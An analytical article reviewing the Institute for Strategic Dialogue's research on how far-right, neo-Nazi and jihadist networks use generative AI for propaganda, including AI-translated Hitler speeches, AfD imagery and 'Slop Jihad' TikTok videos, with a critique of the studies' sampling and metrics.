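# Institute for Strategic Dialogue research on extremist and terrorist use of generative AI

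## The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and how it studies AI-made propaganda

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a London-based non-profit that researches extremism, terrorism and disinformation and works with governments, cities and companies on responses to them. Since 2024 its analysts have documented the use of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) by neo-Nazis, the German far right, supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and online admirers of mass killers. The analysts mostly watch what these groups and individuals post and record what they find, which works well for spotting new kinds of propaganda early but much less well for measuring how much of it there is.

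### The organisation and its funders

ISD dates its work to 2006 and consists of several legally separate non-profits. According to its *Governance* page, the British charity took its present legal form in April 2008, an American corporation followed in August 2009 and a German company in February 2019, and there are sister organisations in France, Jordan and Canada. ISD lists offices in Amman, Berlin, London, Paris, Toronto and Washington DC.

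Governments, technology companies and foundations fund ISD's work. As of April 2024, ISD's *Partnerships & Funders*, which lists donors since 2018, included more than thirty government and multilateral bodies, among them the UK Home Office, the US State Department, the European Commission, the German foreign ministry and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. It also listed Facebook, Google, Microsoft and YouTube as private-sector donors, and the Gates Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Omidyar Group under foundations. The Hewlett Foundation, which is not on the list, has funded general running costs.

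Some of these donors have a stake in what ISD finds. Facebook and YouTube host the material that its analysts collect, and Ofcom regulates such platforms. ISD's *Independence and Ethics* states that the organisation's contracts bar donors from influencing findings and that it may refuse or return money. Outsiders cannot check this for individual studies because the donor list doesn't give amounts or projects. The studies criticise Facebook and YouTube by name, which counts against the suspicion that company money buys gentle treatment. This criticism doesn't address the separate worry that funding from so many security ministries gives ISD a reason to look for threats.

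Critics on the American right also accuse ISD of labeling mainstream conservative opinion as misinformation. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, repeats the accusation. It matters most to ISD's research on AI where analysts decide whom to call far right.

### The publications

Six publications hold most of the evidence:

- Doctor, Fiennes and O’Connor (2024), in *NazTok*, mapped 200 pro-Nazi accounts on TikTok.
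- ISD's *Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism* (2024) covers pro-Hitler posts on four platforms, many of them with speeches that AI had put into English.
- Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, examined AI-generated content from the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the accounts around it.
- Ayad (2025), in *A decade after the ‘Caliphate’*, surveyed Islamic State supporters across social media, messaging applications and websites.
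- Ayad (2026), in *Coordinating Through Chaos*, returned to the same networks a year later and noted their experiments with AI.
- ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes low-quality content, made partly or wholly with AI, that promotes jihadist groups, ideologues or attackers.

Only the German study and the Slop Jihad investigation are mainly about AI. The other four cover AI as one trend among several, so their headline totals include a lot of material made without AI.

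### Far-right, extremist, terrorist

The people and groups in these studies differ in legal status as well as belief. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, following the political scientist Cas Mudde, call a group or person far right if they show at least three of five features: nationalism, racism, xenophobia, opposition to democracy, and advocacy of a strong state. They use the term "far-right extremism" only for nationalism that appeals to racial, ethnic or cultural supremacy. Neither label makes an organisation illegal. The AfD has seats in the German parliament. In July 2024 the German government banned the magazine *Compact*, which the country's domestic intelligence service classes as extremist, but a court later lifted the ban.

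The United Nations and many governments list Islamic State and al-Qaeda as terrorist organisations. Unofficial media groups known as support outlets make or spread propaganda for such organisations without being part of them. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online lets national authorities require platforms to remove terrorist material, but Hiller and Maristany de las Casas point out that this power does not cover other harmful material. That material comes under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but does not define when a risk becomes systemic. An AI image of a knife-wielding migrant may therefore lawfully stay online in a place where an AI video praising an Islamic State execution may not. Neo-Nazi material falls between these two cases, and its legal status varies by country. Holocaust denial, for example,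 is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States.

The True Crime Community fits none of these categories well. ISD uses the name for online circles that admire mass killers, not for the ordinary audience of true-crime stories. Some members celebrate jihadist bombers without supporting any jihadist group.

### What the propagandists make with AI

The simplest use of generative AI is to illustrate a claim, such as one about migrant crime, when an account has no photograph. Accounts also use image generators to make memes and caricatures, such as the images Doctor and colleagues found on TikTok that show minorities as violent threats. Far-right accounts in Germany use AI-generated songs with lyrics as soundtracks. TikTok users who tap a soundtrack see other videos that use it, so a catchy song can also lead them to more propaganda.

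Voice cloning, which uses AI to make new speech that sounds like a particular person, has produced English versions of Adolf Hitler's speeches, and ISD found a video tutorial on how to do it. Ayad reports that Islamic State supporters have turned written texts into audio and produced synthetic newscasts, which let a small outlet imitate a broadcaster without a studio. They have also made AI videos of dead ideologues. In 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), Ayad describes a clip in which Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the group's late leader, appears to give speeches.

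Other tools create fictional people or reproduce the likenesses of real ones. "Larissa Wagner", who posts far-right opinions as a 22-year-old from Brandenburg, is an AI character with a biography and a set of portraits. With video templates, the user supplies a real person's face, and the application puts that person in a ready-made scene, such as dancing or in the stands of a football stadium. Supporters of jihadist violence have done this with Zahran Hashim, who planned the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka and died in them. Related filters redraw official Islamic State footage as anime. Supporters also stage Islamic State scenes in the games Roblox and Minecraft. These scenes look similar and appear in the same surveys, but a game engine draws them, so they are not in themselves evidence about generative AI.

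### How ISD collects its material

Researchers start collecting from accounts, communities or names they already know. The German study began with a seed list of official AfD accounts and other far-right communities that post in German or about Germany. Doctor and colleagues began with a single self-identified Nazi account. For the surveys of Islamic State, simple searches for its leaders' names were enough to find accounts and pages.

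From there the analysts follow connections. In the TikTok study they looked at which accounts the first account followed, then at which accounts those followed. They also searched by sound, and often found extremist videos more easily by song than by keyword. They followed links in profiles to more than 100 pro-Nazi channels on Telegram.

Researchers also find videos through TikTok's main feed, the For You page, which selects videos according to what an account has watched. They open an observation account, watch a few relevant videos and see what TikTok recommends next. During the six-month Slop Jihad investigation, ISD kept its accounts from liking or following anything, and similar videos began to appear after five views. Doctor and colleagues also used one account to follow dozens of pro-Nazi users so they could see private videos. Because the researchers' activity shapes the feed in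 both cases, it shows what an interested user can reach within minutes but provides little evidence of what most people see on TikTok.

Analysts then judge by hand whether each item belongs to the subject and whether AI made it. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas describe the AI test in the most detail. Their analysts looked for deformed hands, garbled lettering, lips out of sync with speech, inconsistent hair, a glossy or painted finish, and implausible scenes, such as members of the governing coalition living on the street. They also ran individual posts through TrueMedia.org, a service that combined several automatic detectors for altered faces, the output of known image generators, visual noise and manipulated audio. They included a post in the sample if it showed at least one of the visual signs or if TrueMedia reported "substantial evidence of manipulation".

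The study could classify an item as AI-made on the basis of one sign, which is a lenient standard. A person with ordinary editing software can also put a minister in rags, so the sample probably contains some false positives, and the study's account of its method includes no error rate. Nobody can repeat the test with the same tool, because TrueMedia closed in January 2025. False positives are less of a problem elsewhere. Hitler made his speeches in German, so an English recording in his voice has to be synthetic, and footage of Hashim at a football match seven years after his death cannot be real.

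The analysts then sort what they have kept. In the German study, they assigned posts to 14 narratives and a residual category, and grouped most of the narratives by whether they attacked an opponent or glorified the nation. For Slop Jihad, ISD sorted by producer, using names, profile pictures, biographies and the share of an account's output that dealt with jihadist groups. This sorting requires knowledge of the subculture, and analysts can make mistakes when users routinely claim to be joking.

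Finally, the analysts record views, likes and shares. In several studies they also report a batch of posts or accounts to the platform and later check what happened to them. Ayad changes or withholds the names of outlets so that readers cannot find them. This is sensible with groups that are recruiting, but it makes it hard for other researchers to check the conclusions against the same accounts.

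### What the numbers can bear

All six studies use purposive samples, meaning that the researchers collected items because they fitted the subject. Such a sample proves that something exists and can show in detail how it works, but it cannot show how common it is, because nobody counted the posts that did not fit. For example, the German study's total of 883 posts reflects its sampling plan. The analysts aimed for about 200 posts per platform, fell short only on YouTube, and took roughly half of the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X from AfD accounts. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas warn that the sample represents neither the spread of AI-generated content across platforms nor the relative activity of different actors.

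The Islamic State surveys show the same thing. In both years Ayad reports 50 accounts on Instagram, 50 on TikTok, 15 channels or groups on WhatsApp and 15 on Telegram. These figures look like quotas, since networks that lose and replace accounts every week are unlikely to be exactly the same size a year later. The rise on Facebook from 300 accounts to 350 is not good evidence of growth, because Ayad capped the Facebook accounts at 350 in the second survey and the whole collection at 500. In an endnote to that survey, Ayad calls the 500 "broadly representative", which is hard to support without a list of the whole population to sample from. Ayad is more careful in the main text, which disclaims any attempt to measure overall size.

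DRI (Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin) found that about 7 percent of posts by AfD party accounts on Facebook and Instagram contained AI-generated content during the 2025 German election. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas calculated much higher rates for AfD accounts between May and October 2024: 23 percent of posts on X, 19 percent on Instagram and 17 percent on Facebook. Unlike the 883, these figures are shares of the accounts' posts.

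View counts are also easy to misread, because a view records only that a video played. One person may account for several views, and may have scrolled past, watched in disgust or been a researcher. Likes and shares are a little more informative, though people also share things to condemn them. None of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind, let alone joined a group or planned an attack. Ayad says the survey does not identify the online influences on the teenagers whom police across Europe linked to Islamic State plots in 2024.

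Other writers also sometimes change what a total means when they repeat it. ISD counted more than 50 million views in 2024 for content that glorified Hitler, questioned the facts about his intentions, or carried his speeches in English. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, later attributed all 50 million views to AI-generated videos. The AI share was certainly large, but the published total does not separate it from the rest.

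Between April 2023 and February 2025, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found AI-generated content steadily harder to recognise, partly because the tools improved and partly because users laid text or artistic filters over the pictures. They conclude that the true amount is probably higher than their count. Analysts who recognise AI content by its mistakes will mostly find crude work, so their samples may miss the most convincing examples. If a later study finds fewer items, the reason might be better software rather than less propaganda.

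ISD's analysts have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas see AI as an addition to established propaganda methods that makes them cheaper and faster. The Slop Jihad investigation presents it as part of a change in how the propaganda looks, who makes it and why. Ayad's surveys support a third position, that AI matters less than weak moderation (the finding, labelling, restricting or removing of content and accounts that break a platform's rules), because old tricks and openly branded videos still get through.

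## Far-right propaganda: AI added to established methods

The evidence for treating AI as an addition to older methods comes mainly from Germany. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas published their study in February 2025, the month of a federal election. They argue that the far right already had its themes, audiences and ways of spreading posts, and that generative AI gave it more pictures, songs and videos to spread, at less cost. They call AI a "powerful complement" to these strategies rather than a "silver bullet".

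The AfD started using AI images early, in August 2022, when Norbert Kleinwächter, one of its members of parliament, posted the party's first one on Facebook. The German press took notice the following March, when he published one that showed migrants as a public threat. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that the party often works with Tannwald Media, an agency owned by Alexander Kleine, a well-known figure on the German far right.

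### What the German accounts posted

The study covers 883 posts made by 92 accounts on five platforms between April 2023 and November 2024. More than 350 came from AfD accounts. The rest came from far-right magazines, Facebook community pages, music channels, invented characters and private individuals.

Hiller and Maristany de las Casas give figures for the AfD's use of AI that range from 17 percent on Facebook to 23 percent on X, but it is slightly unclear whose posts these figures cover. The text describes accounts run by the party and its politicians, while the chart's caption mentions only the main party accounts.

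AI images had become routine for the AfD by 2024. The study's claim of an "increasingly high volume" has less support. AfD accounts published between 43 and 47 AI posts a month in May and June and 52 in October, and September had the fewest of the six months.

Anti-migrant themes appeared in 28 percent of the whole sample. These posts blamed migrants for knife attacks and sexual violence, accused them of living off the welfare system, or called for "remigration", the mass deportation of ethnic minorities whatever their immigration status. The share of anti-migrant posts varied a good deal by platform, as did the share of posts with an AI label.

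| Platform | Sampled posts with anti-migrant themes | Sampled posts labelled as AI | AfD posts using AI, May to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 41% | 3% | 17% |
| Instagram | 38% | 2% | 19% |
| YouTube | 27% | 0% | not calculated |
| X | 23% | under 1% | 23% |
| TikTok | 13% | 14% | not calculated |

Another 15 percent of posts mocked politicians and institutions, mostly members of the governing coalition. Images of women such as Ricarda Lang of the Greens and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, exaggerated their weight or signs of age.

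Other posts flattered viewers by depicting blond, blue-eyed Germans, who were among the most common subjects, especially on TikTok. One account there produced cheerful videos of an imagined future under an AfD government.

The analysts also found 102 far-right music videos made with AI. One YouTube channel with almost 9,000 followers specialised in glossy clips in which migrants threaten blond Germans. One song accused Muslim immigrants of coming to Germany to commit murder, and another warned German women against relationships with Muslim men. These two got little response, typically between 10 and 500 likes and shares. Six other TikTok videos, all urging people to support the AfD to "save Germany", passed 10,000 likes each.

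### New pictures, old methods

Much of this material spread by methods that had nothing to do with AI. On X and Instagram, far-right accounts, often new ones, use hashtags such as #vernetzungstweet ("networking tweet") and ask fellow "patriots" to like, comment on and repost a message, so that the hashtag trends and everyone involved gains followers. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found AI pictures attached to these appeals, including a painted-looking image of a blue train with the AfD logo. The appeals made up about 6 percent of a set of 200 posts, but some drew as many as 6,600 likes and 2,500 reposts.

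Reposting by supporters matters even more on TikTok, which has banned the AfD's federal account since May 2022. Individual politicians and state parliamentary groups still post there, and they ask followers to download their videos and upload them again so that the videos can stay online if the original account is removed. Supporters used the same method for AI content.

AI images sometimes reuse old far-right slogans. One widely shared image carried the slogan "Heimreise statt Einreise!" (roughly, "Travel home instead of immigration!"), which the National Democratic Party, an older far-right party, often used in the 2010s. The magazine *Deutschland Kurier* posted the image first.

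The three AI "influencers" are closer to something new, but they drew little engagement. Besides Larissa Wagner, the analysts found "sophias_world", who supports the AfD and the Kremlin, and "Lara, die blonde Rebellin", an openly fictional character taken from a far-right coming-of-age novel about a 16-year-old girl. All three are presented as young, attractive women who share personal details and worry publicly about their safety, much as real far-right influencers do. Their posts rarely drew more than ten comments. Users often pointed out that the women were AI-generated, and some made fun of the posts. Wagner got no more engagement than the other two, even with an announced internship at *Compact*.

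The best evidence for the study's argument is that AI images did well when an established party or network circulated them, while invented people without such a network attracted hardly anyone. This evidence is limited, because there were only three such accounts and they were crude, with robotic voices and little variety in the poses. Some users defended them by saying that "the message is what counts", so viewers who notice that a post is AI-generated do not necessarily reject it.

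### Reporting posts to the platforms

ISD also tested how platforms respond. Its analysts reported 192 of the collected posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok under each platform's own rules, but did not report any on X. By 16 December 2024, about a month later, the platforms had not removed, restricted or labelled any of the reported posts. Only TikTok replied, and it said that the posts broke no rules.

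During the research, 15 posts from the wider sample disappeared from TikTok and one from Facebook. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas could not establish why, and caution that the removals may have been unrelated to AI. The removals therefore do not show that the platforms were enforcing their AI rules.

Only 4 percent of the whole sample carried an AI label, and most of the labelled posts were on TikTok. Fewer than 2 percent of AfD posts had one, even counting labels the party added itself. When the party disclosed its use of AI, it usually did so in very small type at the edge of the picture instead of using the platform's label.

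The reporting test's result, zero out of 192, is harder to interpret than it looks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans AI content only if it breaks another of its rules, and a painting of an eagle with a German flag breaks none. The study doesn't explain how the analysts chose the 192 posts or how many broke each rule. Some of the material, such as the song about Muslim murderers, looks like clear hate speech, and leaving it up was a failure. But a moderator may have reviewed a post such as the caricature of a minister and decided to leave it up.

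### What the sample leaves unproved

The biggest limitation is that Hiller and Maristany de las Casas collected only AI posts, so they cannot tell whether AI raised engagement. That would require posts without AI from the same accounts, on similar subjects and from the same weeks. Calls to save Germany averaged about 9,500 likes on TikTok, and posts about migrant crime averaged over 5,100 on Instagram, but ordinary photographs might have done just as well.

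Engagement probably depends a lot on the size of the account. One AI image got 88 shares on Facebook when first posted and 279 when an account with 81,000 followers re-uploaded it. A few posts also distort the averages. Two popular videos account for the high YouTube figures on welfare and on the Christian Democrats (CDU), and the Facebook average for shares of anti-CDU content comes from a single post.

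The study contains no production costs or working hours to support the claim that AI saves time and money, though the claim is plausible. It also does not show whether the AfD published more in total after it adopted AI. If the party's staff replaced stock photographs with generated ones, the share of AI posts would rise without any increase in propaganda.

The analysts started from known AfD accounts and far-right communities, so they were likely to find AI being used by people with established methods. They were much more likely to miss a newcomer with no ties to those circles who used AI to build an audience from nothing.

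The evidence supports Hiller and Maristany de las Casas's modest claim that German far-right accounts adopted AI widely and fitted it into what they already did. Their conclusion also makes stronger claims, describing AI as "becoming a core tool" and an "unprecedented opportunity" to reach large audiences. How much the accounts gained from AI remains unknown.

### A legal party among extremist outlets

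About 40 percent of the sample comes from the AfD, a legal party, and the rest includes *Compact*, which German domestic intelligence classes as extremist. ISD's broad definition of the far right can cover both. But the study's policy chapter refers to "far-right extremist" content without separating the posts that meet ISD's narrower definition of extremism from those that don't, so readers cannot tell how much of the unlabelled material was extremist and how much was harsh campaigning by a party with millions of voters.

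The AfD rejects the extremist label and calls the intelligence service's assessments politically motivated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *28,000 AfD supporters flagged as potential extremists by German intelligence*. The AfD's lawyer, Ralf Höcker, argues that the behaviour of a few members cannot justify banning the whole party.

The legal position has changed since ISD collected its data. On 2 May 2025 the federal domestic intelligence agency raised the AfD from a "suspected case" to a "confirmed right-wing extremist" organisation. The agency's main ground was that the party defines the German people by ethnic descent and disparages whole groups on that basis. The AfD sued three days later. Verwaltungsgericht Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), a press release from Cologne's administrative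 court, announced an interim order on 26 February 2026 that bars the agency from applying or publicising the higher classification until the court decides the main case.

The judges did find evidence of potentially unconstitutional positions inside the party, including demands to ban minarets. *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026) reports that the court could not establish in summary proceedings that these positions dominate the party as a whole. The agency still monitors the AfD as a suspected case, the middle of three levels. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027 (Rundschau Online, *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will im März über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln*, 2026).

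Each AfD state branch has its own classification. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* lists the branches in Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg as confirmed extremist. In Lower Saxony, a higher court, also ruling in interim proceedings, has upheld the state agency's decision to raise the local branch's classification. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the judges saw sufficient evidence of a racist idea of the nation and systematic hostility to Muslims.

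### Neo-Nazis on TikTok

The neo-Nazi accounts that ISD studied in 2024 are easier to define. In a study published that July, Doctor and colleagues included a TikTok account only if it had posted several videos promoting Nazism or displayed Nazi symbols in its name or profile. They found 200 such accounts.

AI was one of many techniques these users used. They disguised propaganda videos by opening with shots of cathedrals, used numbers and emojis as code, and kept spare accounts in case they were banned. A Telegram channel with more than 12,000 subscribers told its members to flood TikTok with reactions to a neo-Nazi documentary.

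Music was another old technique. In 2021, ISD described how extremists used certain pop songs to signal to one another. In 2024, its researchers searched TikTok for a song that the Christchurch mosque attacker had played as he drove away, and found 1,200 videos. Seven of the top ten celebrated or recreated the attack.

AI-translated Hitler speeches suited this practice because TikTok users can reuse the sound from someone else's video. Videos that used one such speech, laid over a pop song, as their soundtrack had 1.3 million views. Clips of translated speech also appeared in videos that praised Joseph Goebbels or made coded calls for violence against Jews. After the researchers opened a new account and looked at ten of the network's videos and ten of its profiles, TikTok recommended Nazi propaganda within three videos. In fewer than 25, it recommended an AI-translated Hitler speech over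 a recruitment poster for a white nationalist group.

Doctor and colleagues reported 50 of the accounts, which together had more than 6.2 million views. TikTok initially found no violations, and all 50 were still active the next day. It had banned 15 after two weeks and 23 after a month. This was slow, and the 23 had already collected at least 2 million views, but TikTok did better than in the German test. This may be because a profile with a Nazi slogan is easier to judge than an AfD poster, or because ISD reported whole accounts this time.

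### Hitler's speeches in English

On 2 September 2024 the podcaster Darryl Cooper told the American commentator Tucker Carlson in an interview that the Holocaust was an unintended result of poor planning. The interview prompted ISD to widen the search to X, YouTube and Instagram that month. Posts praising Hitler multiplied after the interview, although the AI-translated speeches had been circulating since at least January.

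ISD's analysts found hundreds of videos with AI-generated English versions of Hitler's speeches. Most of those on TikTok played 20 to 30 seconds of a speech with background music over landscapes, religious symbols or war footage. Users who asked for the full speech were sometimes directed to YouTube. Media Matters, an American group that monitors conservative media, separately found the same kind of audio on TikTok from April 2024 onwards, with a surge from early September. It described many of the translations as poor.

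The analysts compared how easily they could find pro-Hitler material by searching for "Hitler", "Sieg heil", "heil Hitler" and "my fuhrer":

- TikTok blocked three of the four terms and sent users to educational material about the Holocaust. For "Hitler" alone it showed a warning banner.
- Instagram put warnings on two terms and blocked none.
- YouTube had no blocks or warnings, but most of its results were news reports or videos condemning Hitler.
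- X had no blocks or warnings either, and pro-Hitler posts were easiest to find there.

X also recommended such posts. After an analyst opened or bookmarked several pro-Nazi posts, 10 of the first 19 posts in the analyst's feed featured Hitler, praised Nazis or were openly antisemitic.

ISD's total of more than 50 million views includes posts made without AI, but the individual counts give a rough minimum for the AI share. Seven YouTube videos of AI-generated speeches had 6.9 million views, one post on X had 7.9 million, one Instagram video had 4.9 million and one TikTok video had 548,000. These add up to about 20 million, or two-fifths of the total. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, since ISD found hundreds of these videos.

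With the speeches, AI arguably did more than add to older methods. Neo-Nazis could already subtitle a speech or hire an actor to read it, and reposting, borrowed music and links to longer videos were established tactics. But a recording in which Hitler seems to address English speakers directly is a bigger change than an illustration for a post about crime. It also suited a conspiracy theory that censors had kept English translations from the public, which some users repeated under a YouTube video with 1.2 million views. More than half the comments on that video seemed to praise the speech, and an educational disclaimer made no obvious difference.

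By the time the findings came out, TikTok had removed all the videos ISD identified, but copies kept appearing. GNET found that the video with 548,000 views had been uploaded again on 21 October 2025. That month, YouTube removed several translated speeches after users reported them, but the X post with nearly 8 million views was still online.

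## Jihadist propaganda: whether AI is changing its form

Islamic State had a professional media operation long before generative AI, and its supporters still have the archive. ISD's two surveys of those supporters found that AI was one of many things they were experimenting with, and that old official footage drew large audiences. The Slop Jihad investigation, which ISD published about six months after the second survey, gives AI a much larger role. It describes a "fundamental transformation" in the look of jihadist propaganda, led by young people who put attackers' faces into popular video templates.

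### AI in the Islamic State surveys

ISD's analysts reviewed accounts for the first survey in December 2024 and January 2025. Ayad attributed Islamic State's survival online mainly to its unofficial support outlets, which by then numbered at least 93, and to how quickly they reproduced material in a growing range of languages. The largest Facebook page had posted 80 short videos since October 2023 and had more than 1.6 million views. Its most popular clip showed two men in a car listening to a nasheed (an Islamic chant) that Islamic State uses. The next most popular came from an official film and showed children at a religious lesson.

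The second survey covers 500 accounts, channels and websites over a month in December 2025 and January 2026. In its summary, Ayad mentions that supporters used AI to make audio and newscasts and to revive ideologues. The detailed findings don't show how many of these items there were or how often they were viewed, so AI could account for a tenth of the material or for a handful of clips.

The survey has far more on ordinary footage than on AI-generated content. One Bengali-language supporter on Facebook, with about 13,000 followers, got 359,000 views in a month from eight excerpts of official videos. The same account's video of an elderly suicide bomber reached 71,000 views in 18 hours. On TikTok, an account that posted excerpts from Islamic State's early years had more than 283,000 views. On Instagram, a slow-motion video of the group's flag had 231,000 views and 23,000 reposts.

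The largest audience in the survey, more than 286,000 subscribers, belonged to a Telegram channel that passes off Islamic State announcements as neutral news. That figure is misleading because many of the subscribers probably joined for different content. The channel seems to have begun as one about the life of a married Muslim couple, and the outlet that now runs it took it over only in October 2025.

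Ayad reports that individual accounts were getting more engagement than ISD had recorded before, and suggests weaker moderation, how the platforms work or new tactics as possible reasons, but not AI. The increase is hard to check because the survey gives view counts only for selected accounts. The number of accounts can't show growth either, since Ayad capped it. ISD's tally of support outlets did rise, from 93 to 94 between the surveys and to 107 by September 2026, but it includes outlets that are partly or wholly defunct, so it would tend to rise even if activity were flat.

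### Revived leaders, newscasts and official guidance

Supporters have also used AI to revive dead leaders. In one example Ayad described to 404 Media, they placed a dead leader in a meadow full of flowers as a tribute. Ayad called this a "sanctioned" use of AI, though it is unclear from the interview who sanctioned it.

Supporters could already hear dead leaders without AI. The most popular of 90 videos on one Instagram account, with 77,600 views, used recordings of Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, Islamic State's former spokesman, and Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led the group's predecessor. AI adds a moving likeness and, potentially, words the man never spoke. Someone could use that to issue new instructions in a dead leader's name, but the examples ISD describes are tributes.

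Al-Qaeda's supporters also use generative AI. ISD's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (2026), a survey by Ayad, describes accounts that marked the anniversary with AI-generated versions of Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. The same network of accounts was also posting excerpts from a new official al-Qaeda video, so the AI tributes accompanied conventional propaganda rather than replacing it. Al-Qaeda had also published on a large scale without AI, running 5,600 websites at its online peak in 2008.

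Synthetic newscasts date back to at least March 2024, when gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow. *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026) describes how Islamic State supporters celebrated the attack with a bulletin read by an AI-generated Arabic-speaking presenter. Supporters also reuse AI fakes that are already popular elsewhere. Ayad told 404 Media that Islamic State accounts often share an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and Bill Clinton in bed together, supposedly from the Epstein files, as proof of Western degeneracy.

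Jihadist groups' own media have tried to steer the use of AI. In June 2025 an English-language magazine from Islamic State's Afghan affiliate declared that understanding AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, the same category in which jihadist ideologues often place defensive war. The article also warned about deepfakes, surveillance and data collection. According to Harmouch, the publisher later withdrew the religious label, reportedly because other jihadist groups had ridiculed it, but kept the practical advice. An al-Qaeda-linked group had issued a guide to chatbots in 2024.

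Harmouch, who studies how militant groups adapt, says Islamic State's networks want to master AI quickly, while some al-Qaeda supporters also debate whether it changes war at all. One pro-al-Qaeda foundation devoted six instalments of a 2025 series to translations of Western strategic writing about AI, cyberwar and technological change. Other al-Qaeda-linked posts argued that relying on AI for religious research showed ignorance. Harmouch also cites reports that militants have used AI in planning attacks.

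### The Slop Jihad investigation

"AI slop" is low-quality material that people mass-produce with AI and very little effort, usually, according to GNET, to attract clicks and advertising money. ISD's definition of Slop Jihad instead requires the content to be "in service of the 'media jihad'". That phrase comes from the jihadist movement itself. More than a decade ago, an Islamic State publication told propagandists that they were fighters too, and compared them to suicide bombers without belts.

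Over six months ISD found 150 such videos on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. Every video featured at least one jihadist ideologue or attacker. Zahran Hashim, the Sri Lankan bomber, was the most popular subject. Videos showed him playing the piano, working as a DJ, wishing Christians a happy Lent and facing the Christchurch attacker, Brenton Tarrant, at the weigh-in for a cage fight. On 2 September 2026, 42 of the accounts were still active. By 8 September, the day ISD published, all of them were gone. ISD says they "had been removed" but does not say why.

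The videos averaged about 36,000 views each, which is higher than some figures for ordinary propaganda and lower than others.

| Material | Platform | Videos | Total views | Average per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts of official videos, one Bengali-language account | Facebook | 8 | 359,000 | 45,000 |
| Mostly recycled official footage, one support outlet | Facebook | 126 | over 600,000 | 4,800 |
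| Posts backing Islamic State and similar groups, one account | Instagram | 90 | over 709,000 | 7,900 |
| Slop Jihad videos, 71 accounts | TikTok | 150 | over 5.4 million | 36,000 |
| AI cartoon versions of official material, one account | TikTok | 25 | over 137,000 | 5,500 |

These figures allow only a rough comparison, because platforms may count views differently and ISD chose which accounts to describe. Nothing in them suggests that AI by itself attracts an audience. The cartoon versions did about as well per video as plain recycled footage. On TikTok, the highest count ISD gives for a single Slop Jihad video is 187,000 views, while an ordinary Islamic State video in the February survey had 249,000.

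ISD calls TikTok the most important platform for this material and found only a little on Instagram and Facebook. Its method favoured TikTok, though the conclusion may well be right. The analysts identified producers from what TikTok recommended to their observation accounts, drew up keywords from those producers, and tried the same keywords on other platforms. They could easily have missed producers on Instagram who used different names and slang.

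### Who makes the videos, and what they make

ISD sorts the producers into three groups. "Purist Slop Jihadists" support Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group and want its official material to reach people who would never visit an official channel. "Total Christian Death" supporters belong to a branch of the True Crime Community that idolises attackers who killed Christians. They present their mockery as revenge for attacks on Muslims, especially the Christchurch shootings. "Shitposting Slopagandists" are trolls who follow no particular ideologue and use terrorist violence in their content to get attention and upset people.

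Members of all three groups reshare each other's videos and talk in each other's comments. ISD found committed supporters replying to Total Christian Death accounts, and both groups sharing trolls' videos because the videos demeaned victims. The analysts could see these replies and reshares directly, so the finding that the groups mix doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives.

The most popular formats come from ordinary internet culture: stadium clips, dance videos and anime versions of official material. Football fans used the stadium template to make clips of themselves during the 2026 World Cup, while several Slop Jihad clips showed Hashim seated next to Tarrant. ISD repeatedly saw videos of the Moscow concert hall attackers dancing in unison, with the number of people they had killed on screen. One account posted 25 anime versions between June and August.

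Some of the videos are crueller than this list suggests. In 2014 Islamic State filmed itself murdering captives from Camp Speicher, an Iraqi military base. Slop Jihad producers put one of the victims, a young man who had begged for his life, in mock advertisements for potato crisps.

### SpongeBob and "memetic resonance"

Scholars usually say jihadist propaganda has three aims: to spread the message, to justify the group and to frighten its enemies. ISD adds a fourth, "memetic resonance", which it says now includes the other three. ISD never defines the term exactly, but the idea seems to be that a video works when viewers recognise a joke or format they already like and want to share the video, whether or not they care about its doctrine.

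ISD's main example is a TikTok user who made AI videos of the cartoon character SpongeBob as an Islamic State fighter. One video copies a real Islamic State film in which the group drowned prisoners in a cage. In the cartoon, the prisoners are pigs in orange jumpsuits, representing the Syrian government of Ahmad al-Sharaa, an enemy of Islamic State. In another, SpongeBob drives a pickup truck through the desert while his neighbour Squidward fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a lorry full of pigs.

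Children know the characters in these cartoons, and many people in the Middle East and North Africa also know the running joke the user borrowed about Qa' el-Hamour, the regional stand-in for SpongeBob's home town. Islamic State supporters will recognise the cage and the pickup, and anyone who follows Syrian politics will understand the pigs. One short cartoon can therefore entertain a teenager who has never seen an official Islamic State video and also convey the group's current position on Syria.

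The drowning video had only 3,970 views, while the desert chase had more than 34,500. The desert chase was the freer version and may have spread further because it required less inside knowledge, but two videos are too few to tell. Views are also a poor measure of resonance. A count of how many other users remade the cartoons or borrowed the characters would be more useful, but ISD doesn't give one.

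### Has delight in violence replaced ideology?

ISD argues that younger supporters have "completely eschewed" the groups' guidance to use AI responsibly. It also argues that most of the people involved are united less by belief than by shared enjoyment of violence. On this account, a user who cares nothing for Islamic State's theology may still cheer because an attacker has humiliated a victim.

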